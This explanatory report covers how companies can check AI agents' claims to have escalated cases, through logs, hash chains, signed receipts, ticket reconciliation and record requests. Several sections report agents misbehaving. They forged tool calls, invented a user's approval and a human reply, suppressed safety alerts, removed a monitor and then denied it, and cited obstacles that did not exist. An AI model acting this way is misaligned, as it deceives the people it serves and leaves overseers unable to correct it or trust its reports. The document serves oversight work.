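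A transcript can verify an agent's report only if the transcript is genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of forged tool calls. Querying the target system would expose a forged call because the change it describes wouldn't be there.

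### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own models

The leading developers now check whether their own models falsely claim to have completed tasks, and publish some results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, found the model less likely than its predecessors to make such claims.

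Anthropic also ran a classifier over the model's training episodes to find final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, the classifier flagged 0.18% of this model's episodes, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The rates for other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, so most of the improvement came before this release.

Both figures can be right because Smyth and colleagues' 59% for Claude Opus 5 is a share of incomplete reviews, while Anthropic's figure is a share of all training episodes, including those in which the model finished the job and had nothing to hide. Anthropic also built its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases and didn't count silent omissions as a separate category. Its figure is best read as a minimum, and is more useful for comparing Claude models than for predicting how often a product's agent will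 mislead someone.

The same card describes some rare incidents from Anthropic's own use of the model that matter more for escalations than the percentages do. In one, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a person, whose name it had made up, had replied "well done Claude!", and it reset the count. Anyone who relied on that count would have believed that someone was dealing with the alerts. An agent's description of an approval or reply should therefore never substitute for a message sent from the person's own user account.

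According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A report that omits an obstacle may contain no false sentences. For example, an agent could report that it had "sent the case to the night team" without mentioning that the team's inbox had rejected it.

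### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing routine coding work inside the company had weakened the software that monitors AI agents for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the incidents to 3 and 6 October. In both incidents, a safeguard failed and a report about it was misleading.

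In the earlier incident, a researcher had told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post messages while it searched the company's chat system. The agent took this to include safety alerts and suppressed them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but left out the suppressed alerts. Checking only the agent's statements or only the monitor's log would have missed the fault, because the statements were true and the log showed a working monitor. Comparing the monitor's findings with the alerts that people received would have revealed it.

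In the later incident, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while moving a program to a new setup, then reported the work as done without mentioning the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it. The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it* quotes part of the reply, which OpenAI calls false: "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it."

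Reporters covering the disclosure didn't explain how OpenAI found out that the denial was false. Comparing the program before and after the agent's work would have been enough to show this without relying on the agent's honesty, whereas asking the agent again might well have produced the same answer.

OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. It suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence (as worded in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026), but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The company didn't put either incident in its most severe category, and no automatic system stopped either run.

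### Better models, instructions and a second agent

Better models mislead fewer customers when they fail less often, even if they report a larger share of their failures as successes. Suppose one agent fails 20% of its tasks and reports success in 40% of those failures, so that it misleads 8% of customers. A stronger agent that fails 5% of its tasks and reports success in 60% of those failures misleads only 3%. To judge whether a new model is an improvement, a company needs to measure both how often it fails and how often it reports those failures as successes.

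It is less clear whether newer models are also more honest when they fail, but training can make a large difference in tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives pretending to have completed a task as an example of the most common failures. Training cut "covert actions", a broader category that covers withholding or distorting relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model, though some rare, serious failures remained.

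OpenAI had also trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, after tracing o3's false claims to a scoring system that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. Smyth and colleagues still found the later GPT-5.6 models misleading in 93.6% of the reviews those models left incomplete. Within the Claude and GPT families, the researchers found no sign that more capable models were more honest about incomplete work.

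Results for the latest models are mixed. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but Astra was the model that removed the monitor and denied it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI cancelled the launch of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because internal tests had found more deception.

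Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, than in those of any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low rate of false claims in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago, so companies have more reason to check samples of real cases.

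There is little evidence that instructing an AI to verify works. Advani gave the AI judges a checklist of five completion criteria and, in a separate trial, told them to go through the run step by step. Neither made much difference. The judges were older models, and newer ones might use such instructions better. The trials also don't show what would happen if a company told the agent itself to look up the ticket before reporting a handoff. That seems worth trying, since the lookup would at least give the model the correct answer. But the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests were told to report how they had scoped their reviews, and most of those with incomplete reviews still misled the reader.

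A second agent can share the first one's mistakes. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents and forbade others to do so. Delegation made the reviews more complete. Among reviews that were still incomplete, it made the Claude models misleading more often and didn't make any of the GPT models significantly more honest. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In OpenAI's incident of 3 October, a subagent warned against silencing the alerts but made the change when the main agent insisted.

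Separate monitors can miss problems too. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that Astra, while working on safety research, reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the company's AI monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. A checker should therefore also test an agent's claim that it couldn't reach a colleague.

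There is better evidence for a second system that can block an action before it happens. Anthropic reports that when a Claude agent wrote instructions to a subagent in its user's name and falsely claimed that the user had written a review, an automatic permission check blocked the command. OpenAI has now specifically instructed its reviewing agent to block attempts to disable monitoring. These checks protect against harmful actions but not against missed handoffs, because they only work when an agent attempts an action.

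For handoffs, a second checker is most likely to help if it can query the help desk itself, and an ordinary program with that access can do most of the checking. The company could have its software send the confirmation, and only after it has found the ticket. The model might still write "I've passed this to a colleague" before then, so the software would also have to detect and hold back such sentences, and it would probably miss some.

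## Keeping logs and matching them with the recipient's records

A company can check a single handoff by looking up its ticket. To check a month of handoffs, it needs to log what its agent did and compare that log with the records of whoever was meant to receive the cases. Engineers decide what goes into the log long before anyone asks for a check, and nobody can later recover a field that the software didn't record.

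### What the log needs to contain

For the handoff of the customer whose father's emergency alarm had lost its connection, a useful log entry might look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Example | What a checker can test with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The customer's message of 14:00 | Whether the case called for a handoff |
| Rule version | Handoff rules, version 7 | Whether the decision followed the rules in force that day |
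| Decision | Hand off; decided by the agent | Who or what decided, and whether rightly |
| Recipient | Urgent repairs queue | Whether the case went to the right place |
| Content, or its hash | Hash of the ticket text | Whether the help desk received what the agent sent |
| Time | 14:05:52 | Whether the handoff met its deadline |
| Delivery result | Help desk returned ticket 88213 | Whether the call succeeded |
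| Acknowledgement | A staff account took the ticket at 14:19 | Whether anyone at the other end responded |
| Shared identifier | H-2071, stored in both systems | Which ticket belongs to which log entry |

Many logs have an entry for each action but leave out most of these fields. Nian and colleagues therefore distinguish *coverage*, whether an action appears in the log, from *fidelity*, whether its entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. A log with perfect coverage could list 500 handoffs without recording where they went. Standards may not fix this. Zhao points out that a current draft standard for authorizing agents sets seven minimum fields, which include the action requested but not details such as its recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the agent sent an email but not who received it.

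The decision field should also record decisions not to escalate. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do and logs each refusal as a separate signed event. A company that reviews flagged conversations needs to do the same, or nobody will be able to reread the cases it decided not to escalate. The system also takes its times from the component that keeps the log and treats other clocks as advisory, which avoids some disputes about deadlines.

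The shared identifier probably saves the most work later. The agent's software should create it before making the call and send it with the case. The help desk's own ticket number is a poor substitute because the agent never receives it if the connection drops before the reply arrives. Even then, a checker can search the help desk's records for the shared identifier, H-2071.

When a case passes through several organisations, someone has to make sure they all keep its identifier. For multi-agent systems, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

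### What hashes, chains and signatures protect

A hash, the fingerprint that identified attachments in the email example, is a short string of fixed length that software can compute from any data. The same data always give the same hash, and in practice nobody can find different data that give the same one. If the help desk hashes the ticket text and gets the value in the agent's log, the ticket text is identical to the text the agent hashed. Even a small change gives a different hash, so the values won't match if the help desk adds a footer before hashing.

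In a *hash chain*, each new hash covers both the new log entry and the previous hash. In a toy version, a log lists three handoffs by ticket number: 12, 40 and 7. Each hash comes from multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the ticket number and keeping the last two digits. The first calculation uses 0 as the previous hash, so the hashes are 12, 76 and 35. Every evening, the company sends the newest hash to an outsider, who writes it down.

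| What happens | Tickets in the log | Hashes in the log | Do the hashes fit the tickets? | Outsider's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 40, 7 | 12, 76, 35 | Yes | 35, which agrees |
| Someone later changes 12 to 13 | 13, 40, 7 | 12, 76, 35 | No | 35, which agrees |
| Someone changes 12 to 13 and recalculates the hashes | 13, 40, 7 | 13, 79, 44 | Yes | 35, which disagrees |
| Someone later deletes the last entry | 12, 40 | 12, 76 | Yes | 35, which disagrees |
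| The software never logs ticket 40 | 12, 7 | 12, 43 | Yes | 43, which agrees |

By itself, the chain catches only careless edits, because its calculation contains no secret and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can rebuild it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) adds that no later entry protects the last one, which often holds the final result and is therefore the one most worth changing. The outsider's note exposes a rebuilt or shortened chain, so the protection depends on how independent the outsider is. No check in the table exposes the last case, because the software built a valid chain from the entries it did write.

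A signer computes a *digital signature* from the data with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data. Someone without the private key can't change a signed log and validly sign the new version, but the company can if it holds the key. A valid signature also doesn't show that the entries are true.

Some systems arrange the hashes as a tree instead of a chain, which lets a checker confirm that one entry is in the log without reading the rest. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), such a proof takes 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries. A parent could use this kind of proof to confirm that an alert is in a company's log without seeing other families' entries. But Zhang's system runs on a single machine, and someone with full control of that machine can rebuild the tree too.

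Most agents lack even these protections. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), they typically write their logs to a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

Chains also make deletion difficult, because removing one entry breaks the chain and looks like tampering. *Bounded Loops* therefore keeps or deletes whole runs and removes sensitive details before hashing. A company that logs conversations about suicide will sometimes have to delete one. It could store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact. The hash should also cover some random data. Otherwise, someone could recover a phone number by hashing every possible number and finding the match.

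### A log that was false when written

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the program that keeps the log records events incorrectly from the start. They gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs, they made aider omit a reply from the model. In another 14, they made it add a claim, never made by the model, that every test had passed.

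The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. This was almost guaranteed because the chain covered whatever aider wrote, so this half of the result demonstrates the principle more than it tests it. The researchers also kept a second log outside aider, which recorded everything that passed between aider and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions, with no false alarms on 28 untouched aider records from the same tasks.

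That test was easy because the researchers knew what they had planted. In a harder one, they fixed every comparison rule before collecting any records, ran three coding agents 84 times, and altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 altered copies. It found no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 unaltered records, but it did find omissions in 15 of them, which turned out to be real.

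They came from SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that the researchers had not modified. Its records were missing 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent it in these runs. SWE-agent had refused most of these calls, either because the model sent several at once or because it added a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and had logged neither the calls nor the refusals. If a customer-facing agent did this with an alert, the log wouldn't show that the model had tried to send one.

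Reading the records more carefully is a poor substitute for a second log. Dai and colleagues gave 115 altered records and their originals to AI models and a panel of people. The best model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals, while the panel noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. Another model noticed 85% but also wrongly suspected 42% of the originals.

In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's record. The log of messages to and from the model therefore also showed a pass. A separate log of what the computer had run revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. For a handoff, the equivalent of that separate log is a record made at the receiving end.

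These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and nobody needed alerting, so the detection rates may not apply to escalations. But the reason the chain failed does apply, and it is a common weakness. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Four ways to record the same handoff

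Suppose the agent calls the help desk to open the ticket about the alarm. What the record proves depends heavily on who recorded the call.

In an agent's own log, the software that makes the call also writes the entry. This takes almost no extra work because most agents already do it. But the software can omit a handoff or record one that never happened, and the operator can edit the file later.

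**A proxy that records every tool call.** A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe one that works as follows:

1. Before the agent goes into use, developers wrap each tool in a small program that passes on every request and answer and copies both to a log. Two further recorders log the agent's typed commands and its changes to files.
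2. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them.
3. After each session, a script compares the agent's account with the logs in both directions. It looks for calls the agent reported but never made, calls it made but never reported, and calls with different details.
4. The script gives the session a score from 0 to 1 for how well the two agree.

The third step matters because an agent can misreport a call it actually made. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request was for Ashburn. They have not yet published full results, so it isn't clear how often the script catches such errors or raises false alarms.

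A proxy doesn't log actions that bypass it. Rhodes and Kang treat a log's completeness as an assumption about how a company sets up its systems, and cryptography can't guarantee it. They support this assumption by giving only one component the credentials needed to change anything. If only the proxy has the help desk's password, the agent can't open a ticket without leaving a record. But the operator runs the proxy and could still change its log.

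The privacy risk is considerable because the proxy stores full requests and answers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may hold personal data and details of access rights, which makes it attractive to attackers.

**A receipt signed by a separate verifier.** Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, replaces the plain log entry with a signed receipt:

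*Rᵢ = (id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, tᵢ, σ)*

Here *Rᵢ* is the receipt for action *i*, and *id* is its unique identifier. *Tool* is the name of the function the agent called, which in this case opens tickets. *Args_hash* is the hash of what the agent sent, including the queue and the text, and *result_hash* is the hash of what came back, including the ticket number. *Tᵢ* is the time, and *σ* is the verifier's signature.

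A wrapper around the tools hashes the agent's request, forwards it, hashes the answer and passes everything to the verifier. The verifier signs a receipt with a key that the agent doesn't have. If the company later produces the text it says the agent sent, a checker can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. The recipient, rule version and decision can't be read from the receipt, so the company has to keep the original request too. Without that request, the receipt proves only that the agent called the ticket tool at a certain time.

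The agent can't forge these receipts, but the operator may be able to, because Gupta runs the verifier as a local service and whoever controls the wrapper decides what the verifier signs. An outside firm could run the verifier instead, but Gupta's verifier rejects any action that lacks a receipt, so an outage at the firm could stop an alert from going out. For safeguards, it would be better to send the alert and record that the receipt is missing.

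Receipts expose less private information than a proxy does if only the receipts go to an outsider and the requests stay inside the company. Gupta reports that the whole system, which also includes software that watches for suspicious actions, slowed agents by less than 6.5% on average. The false-alarm rate is under 7% in the paper's text but 9% in a table, and the paper doesn't test whether an operator could obtain false receipts.

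**A receipt signed by the recipient.** Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, has the service that receives the call sign for it, much as a customer signs for a parcel:

1. The agent's owner gives it an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The agent presents the token to the help desk, which checks it and opens the ticket.
3. The help desk writes a receipt with the type of action, the hashes of the request and the answer, the time, and whether the action succeeded, failed or met with a refusal.
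4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log that accepts additions but no changes.
5. The owner finds the receipts that belong to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor its operator can forge such a receipt without the help desk's key. But the help desk could sign a false receipt or sign an old one again, and whoever runs the public log could hold back some receipts when the owner asks for them. An agent that never calls the help desk leaves no receipt, so on a day without receipts the owner can't tell whether the agent had nothing to hand off or failed to hand it off.

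Encrypting a receipt hides its contents but not which service signed it. If a crisis line signed receipts, a public log would show that it had received a case under a particular token, and anyone with that token could look up every receipt linked to it.

Each receipt takes only 467 bytes and about half a millisecond of computing. But every recipient has to take part, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. In most of the rival systems Figuera compares, the agent's own platform or a gateway run by the operator signs instead of the recipient, which is easier to introduce but proves less.

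Receipts from recipients would help a firm that uses an agent to deal with outside suppliers a lot, but would help a parent little. Only the agent's owner can read the receipts, and in the parent's case the owner is the chatbot company. Figuera suggests letting a regulator read them too, but has not built this. If the company runs its own help desk, it also holds the help desk's key, so an outsider would still have to trust the company.

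| Design | Who could falsify an entry | How a handoff could go unrecorded | Privacy cost | Work to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own log | Agent's software, malicious tools, operator | The software doesn't write it | Data stay with the operator | Almost none |
| Proxy (Vispute and Kadam) | Operator | The agent uses a route without a proxy | A second full copy of sensitive data | Wrapping every tool |
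| Verifier's receipt (Gupta) | Whoever controls the wrapper or the verifier's key | The agent bypasses the wrapper | Hashes and times, plus the stored originals | Wrapping every tool and running a verifier |
| Recipient's receipt (Figuera) | The recipient | The recipient doesn't issue it, or the public log withholds it | The public can see which service signed | Changes by every recipient |

All of these records need limits on who can read them and how long they are kept. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) points out that receipts can retain sensitive content or identifiers that link one person's actions.

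For most companies today, the best combination is probably a proxy plus the recipient's ordinary records. The help desk only has to export its tickets, ideally directly to the checker, and doesn't need to sign anything.

### Matching 500 handoffs with the help desk's tickets

Suppose an agent's log lists 500 handoffs in March, and the help desk exports 482 tickets opened by the agent's account. The records share no identifier, so the checker pairs each log entry with a ticket for the same customer, in the same queue, at most five minutes apart, and uses each ticket only once. This gives 470 pairs and leaves 30 log entries and 12 tickets unmatched.

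The two error rates have different denominators:

- Logged handoffs without a ticket: 30 of 500, or 6.0%. These may be customers whom the agent told about a colleague who never received the case.
- Tickets without a log entry: 12 of 482, or 2.5%. These suggest that the agent's log is incomplete.

Auditors would call the first a test of occurrence and the second a test of completeness. Comparing only the totals would show a gap of 18, although 42 items lack a counterpart.

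Some of the 42 are probably faults in the matching. The checker looks into them one cause at a time.

| What the checker finds | Log entries still without a ticket | Tickets still without a log entry |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 30 | 12 |
| One help-desk server's clock ran six minutes fast, so seven genuine pairs fell outside the five-minute limit | 23 | 5 |
| Eight log entries are retries of handoffs that already have a ticket | 15 | 5 |
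| Staff merged three tickets into older ones before the export, as the ticket histories show | 12 | 5 |
| The help desk opened a duplicate ticket for two handoffs | 12 | 3 |

Each match that the wrong clock prevented produced two errors, an unmatched log entry and an unmatched ticket. A case sent to the wrong queue does the same, so the checker should compare the unmatched entries with the unmatched tickets before treating them as separate problems.

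Retries and duplicates also change the denominators. Without the eight retries, the log contains 492 separate handoffs, of which 12 (2.4%) have no ticket. Adding the three merged tickets and removing the two duplicates gives 483 separate cases at the help desk, of which three (0.6%) have no log entry.

The 12 are urgent. Someone should contact those customers, then find out whether the calls failed or the agent never made them. The three are less urgent, but the company can't treat the log as complete until it knows why they have no entries. The agent's software may have crashed before it could write them, or a member of staff may have opened the tickets by hand from the agent's account.

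If the records had shared an identifier, the checker could have avoided the clock problem and recognised the retries and duplicates at once, provided that each retry kept the identifier of the first attempt. Other rules for spotting duplicates are cruder. Figuera, for example, counts two receipts as one event if they have the same service, token, action and hashes and fall within the same second, so a retry ten seconds later would count as a new event.

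Each explanation in the table lowers an error rate, so a company has an incentive to find many of them. When Dai and colleagues allowed only the exceptions they had listed beforehand, their comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After they looked at the records and added more exceptions, it flagged one. The additions were reasonable, but such a result doesn't show how well the rules will work on new records, so they fixed the rules in advance for their later test. Exceptions can also hide real faults. In a follow-up with another coding agent, an exception for shortened text let through a test result that the researchers had changed from failed to passed.

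The checker should therefore set the matching rules and the acceptable explanations beforehand, as part of the decision rule, and should report the first-pass figures (6.0% and 2.5%) beside the final ones. Each explanation also needs its own evidence, such as the server's clock settings or the history of the merged ticket.

Matching rules can also be too loose. If the checker allowed a whole day between entry and ticket, the entry for a customer's morning complaint could match a ticket about something else that evening. Dai and colleagues tested for this by comparing 199 unaltered records with the outside log of a different task, and their comparison rejected every one. A company can run a similar test by matching March's handoffs against April's tickets with the dates shifted by a month. If many pair up, the rules are too loose.

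Both error rates still leave out the customers whom the agent should have handed off and never tried to.

### What a matched ticket leaves open

After these steps, 480 handoffs have both a log entry and a ticket. This is good evidence that the cases reached the help desk's software, but weaker evidence that they reached a person.

An acknowledgement may not show that a person read the ticket. The log entry for the alarm shows that a staff account took the ticket at 14:19, but the staff member may have read it carefully or taken ten tickets at once to clear the queue. Some help desks also use an AI agent to sort and answer new tickets, so one agent can hand a case to another and both logs will look perfect without a person seeing the case. The checker should find out which accounts belong to people.

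A record is more convincing if someone could have made it only by dealing with the case. Here, the company's phone system might show a six-minute call to the customer that afternoon, and the ticket might include the alarm's model number, which she hadn't given to the agent. Even with both records, the alarm could still be disconnected.

Published work on agents covers logging actions much more than checking results or recovering from mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents and found that 37 clearly described records of what an agent did. Four clearly described an independent check of the result, and two clearly described a way to recover from a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. Companies may also have controls that they don't publish.

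Shi and DiFranzo also warn that an operator can have a complete technical record while the person affected has no identifier to quote and nowhere to take a complaint. The missing identifier would be easy to provide. If the agent had given the customer the reference H-2071, she could have rung at six o'clock to ask why nobody had called, and the company could have found the case quickly.

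## Getting records out of commercial AI products

Most people who want to check whether an AI company kept a promise don't work there. A parent who suspects that an alert never went out has to ask the company for its records, and may find that it has deleted them or won't share them. Business customers can usually get more records than parents can, although companies make many of their promises about teenagers' safety to parents.

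### What vendors keep

The published terms for three consumer chatbots in 2025 looked similar until a conversation raised a safety concern.

| Product | After the user deletes a chat | What the company could keep for longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Deletion within 30 days | Data needed for security or legal reasons |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Deletion within 30 days | The text of chats flagged for breaking its usage policy, for up to two years, and their safety scores, for up to seven |
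| Gemini (Google) | Deletion from the user's account | Chats that human reviewers had seen, for up to three years, detached from the account |

Temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, stayed on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days and on Google's for up to 72 hours.

The last column matters most for checking escalations. Under Anthropic's terms, someone checking in the third year might find a safety score but not the conversation behind it. They could tell that software had detected something, but nobody could judge whether the software was right. Google's reviewed chats are detached from their accounts, which makes them hard to match with a particular family's complaint.

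Retention terms change, so a checker needs the version that applied on the day being checked. In August 2025, for instance, Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for new chats that users let it train on. Courts can also override a company's terms. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (Belanger, 2025) describes an order requiring OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including deleted and temporary chats. The court ended that requirement later the same year, but for several months OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted.

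Some business customers have *zero-retention* contracts, under which the vendor doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it keep the results of its safety classifiers even for these customers. The text of the prompts and answers is preserved only if the customer keeps its own log.

### What a business customer can export

OpenAI offers a Compliance Platform to organisations with Enterprise or Edu accounts. It supplies logs to tools that search documents for lawsuits, detect data leaks and monitor security. In December 2025, OpenAI added log files that nobody can alter, each covering a set period and available within minutes. The platform also has an older kind of access that shows the workspace in its current state, so it does not show what was there before someone deleted or edited something.

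The main logs, including conversation messages and administrators' actions, are available for only 30 days, according to *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, Fivetran's documentation for a tool that copies the logs into a customer's database. Fivetran attributes the limit to OpenAI.

Suppose a university can retrieve its chatbot's logs for only 30 days. On 10 March the chatbot promises to refer a student to the counselling service, and on 20 April the student complains that nobody called. The log for 10 March was available until about 9 April. The university still has the entry if it copies the logs every week, but if it starts collecting them only after the complaint, it gets nothing from before 21 March. Copying the logs only at the end of each quarter would capture about a third of them.

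Message exports may not include the records that show an escalation. Fivetran lists twelve tables that it updates continuously, including tables for messages, logins, apps, custom agents and coding sessions. None of the table names suggests safety flags, reviewers' decisions or notifications to parents and trusted contacts. The names are weak evidence, since a flag could be a field inside another table, but a buyer should assume that these records stay inside OpenAI until the company shows otherwise. The platform isn't available for ordinary family accounts, so parents have even less access.

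### What the product's hooks expose

Even a fully cooperative vendor can share only what its software recorded. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limits an outside checker. They designed a scheme in which a company deposits money to back a promise that its agent will follow certain rules, and a user who finds a violation can claim a payout.

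The evidence comes from *hooks*, points in the agent's software where another program can observe each tool call and its result. The company stores the full record, and the user receives a signed hash after every entry. When the user makes a claim, the company sends the record to an independent verifier. The verifier compares the record with the hashes, then runs a program that tests whether the agent broke the rule.

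Hua and colleagues tried this on 709 test runs in which agents had broken at least one rule. The checks detected a violation in 451 of them (63.6%), but the rate varied widely between tests. In one test, attackers tried to trick agents into specific acts, such as sending a particular phishing link, and the checks caught 93% of the successful attacks. In simulated customer service, which is closer to the handoffs discussed here, the checks caught only 49 of 274 violating runs (18%).

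The customer-service rules often depended on what the customer had agreed to, but customers agreed in ordinary conversation, so a program looking for a recorded approval couldn't find one. When the researchers changed the software to record such things explicitly, for example by giving the agent a tool that asks for permission and stores the answer, detection rose to 164 of 274 runs (60%). Across all the tests, detection reached 79.8%.

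These rates are approximate. Outside the attack test, three AI models decided by majority vote which runs contained violations, and their verdicts matched those of human readers on 51 of 60 sampled runs. The checks raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without a violation. In one, a user gave the agent his wife's address and asked it to email her hotel details. The check flagged the email because her address wasn't on the structured list of permitted recipients.

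Buyers should ask for structured fields as well as logs, because if a product records a customer's consent to a transfer only as a sentence in a chat, somebody will probably have to read the chats to check it. Recording more needn't be slow or expensive. The whole scheme added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call and cost under a cent per session.

Even with better fields, hooks miss any action that bypasses them, as proxies do. If the agent uses a general tool such as a command line, the record also contains only the command and not its effects, so it could show that the agent ran a program called "notify parent" but not that a message went out. All five kinds of rule that Hua and colleagues built restrict what an agent may do, and none requires it to alert anyone.

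Their treatment of missing records is well worth borrowing, though. The company has three days to produce a record that matches the hashes, or the user gets the money. Under Zhao's rules, a missing record makes a claim undecidable. That verdict is right on the facts, but it benefits a company that has lost its logs. A contract can keep that verdict and still make the party that lost the record pay.

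### Contracts, access requests, regulators and courts

| Route | Who can use it | What it can yield | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Business customers | Whatever the vendor has agreed to supply | The customer has to ask before signing |
| Data access request | The person the data concern | Their own chats, and possibly flags and alerts tied to their account | The company decides where to search |
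| Regulator's demand | A regulator acting within its powers | Policies, internal documents, particular conversations | Delay and legal challenges |
| Court disclosure | Parties to a lawsuit | Any relevant record, including reviewers' decisions and emails | Cost, time and confidentiality orders |

Researchers have no reliable way to get records from commercial AI products on their own. They can sign an agreement with the company, ask users to download and donate their chats, or test the product from outside.

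A contract is the cheapest way to get records for those who can use one, but standard terms give a customer little leverage after a failure. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A small customer's claim may therefore be worth less than it would cost to prove. Such a customer would probably benefit more from a term requiring the provider to keep and hand over specific records than from a general right to damages.

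A *data access request* asks a company for the personal data it holds about the person asking. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company normally has one month to reply and can take two more for complicated requests. A safety flag attached to someone's account is probably personal data. A standard download of chats may leave out flags, review outcomes and notifications, so users should ask for them by name. Parents generally can't get an older teenager's conversations this way. But an alert sent to a mother's phone number is data about her too, so she can ask for every alert addressed to her, with its time and delivery status. If the company replies that there were none, she can compare that written statement with her phone company's records.

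Regulators can ask for more, but they are slow and often rely on the company's own account. Canadian privacy regulators began a joint investigation of ChatGPT in May 2023 and reported their findings in May 2026, according to the dates in *Newsroom*, from British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC). BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* describes their evidence as written statements from OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with employees, the regulators' own tests and public sources. That evidence may be enough to judge a company's policies, but it wouldn't show whether a particular alert went out on a particular evening.

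The police can request records separately. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations, for instance through search warrants, and disclosed data for 62. It received another 224 requests for details such as names and payment records, and disclosed data for 146. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. The police may therefore have records that a family can't get itself.

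Courts can order very large disclosures. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that a federal judge upheld an order in January 2026 for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs in a copyright case. These logs would be almost useless for checking an alert. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they leave out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise accounts, and OpenAI removed personal details, so nobody could match a conversation with a parent's phone.

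### British Columbia's demand for the Tumbler Ridge records

British Columbia has tried two of these routes at once. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in the province. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. Provincial officials asked to see her conversations, but OpenAI refused, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the company had given the conversations only to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

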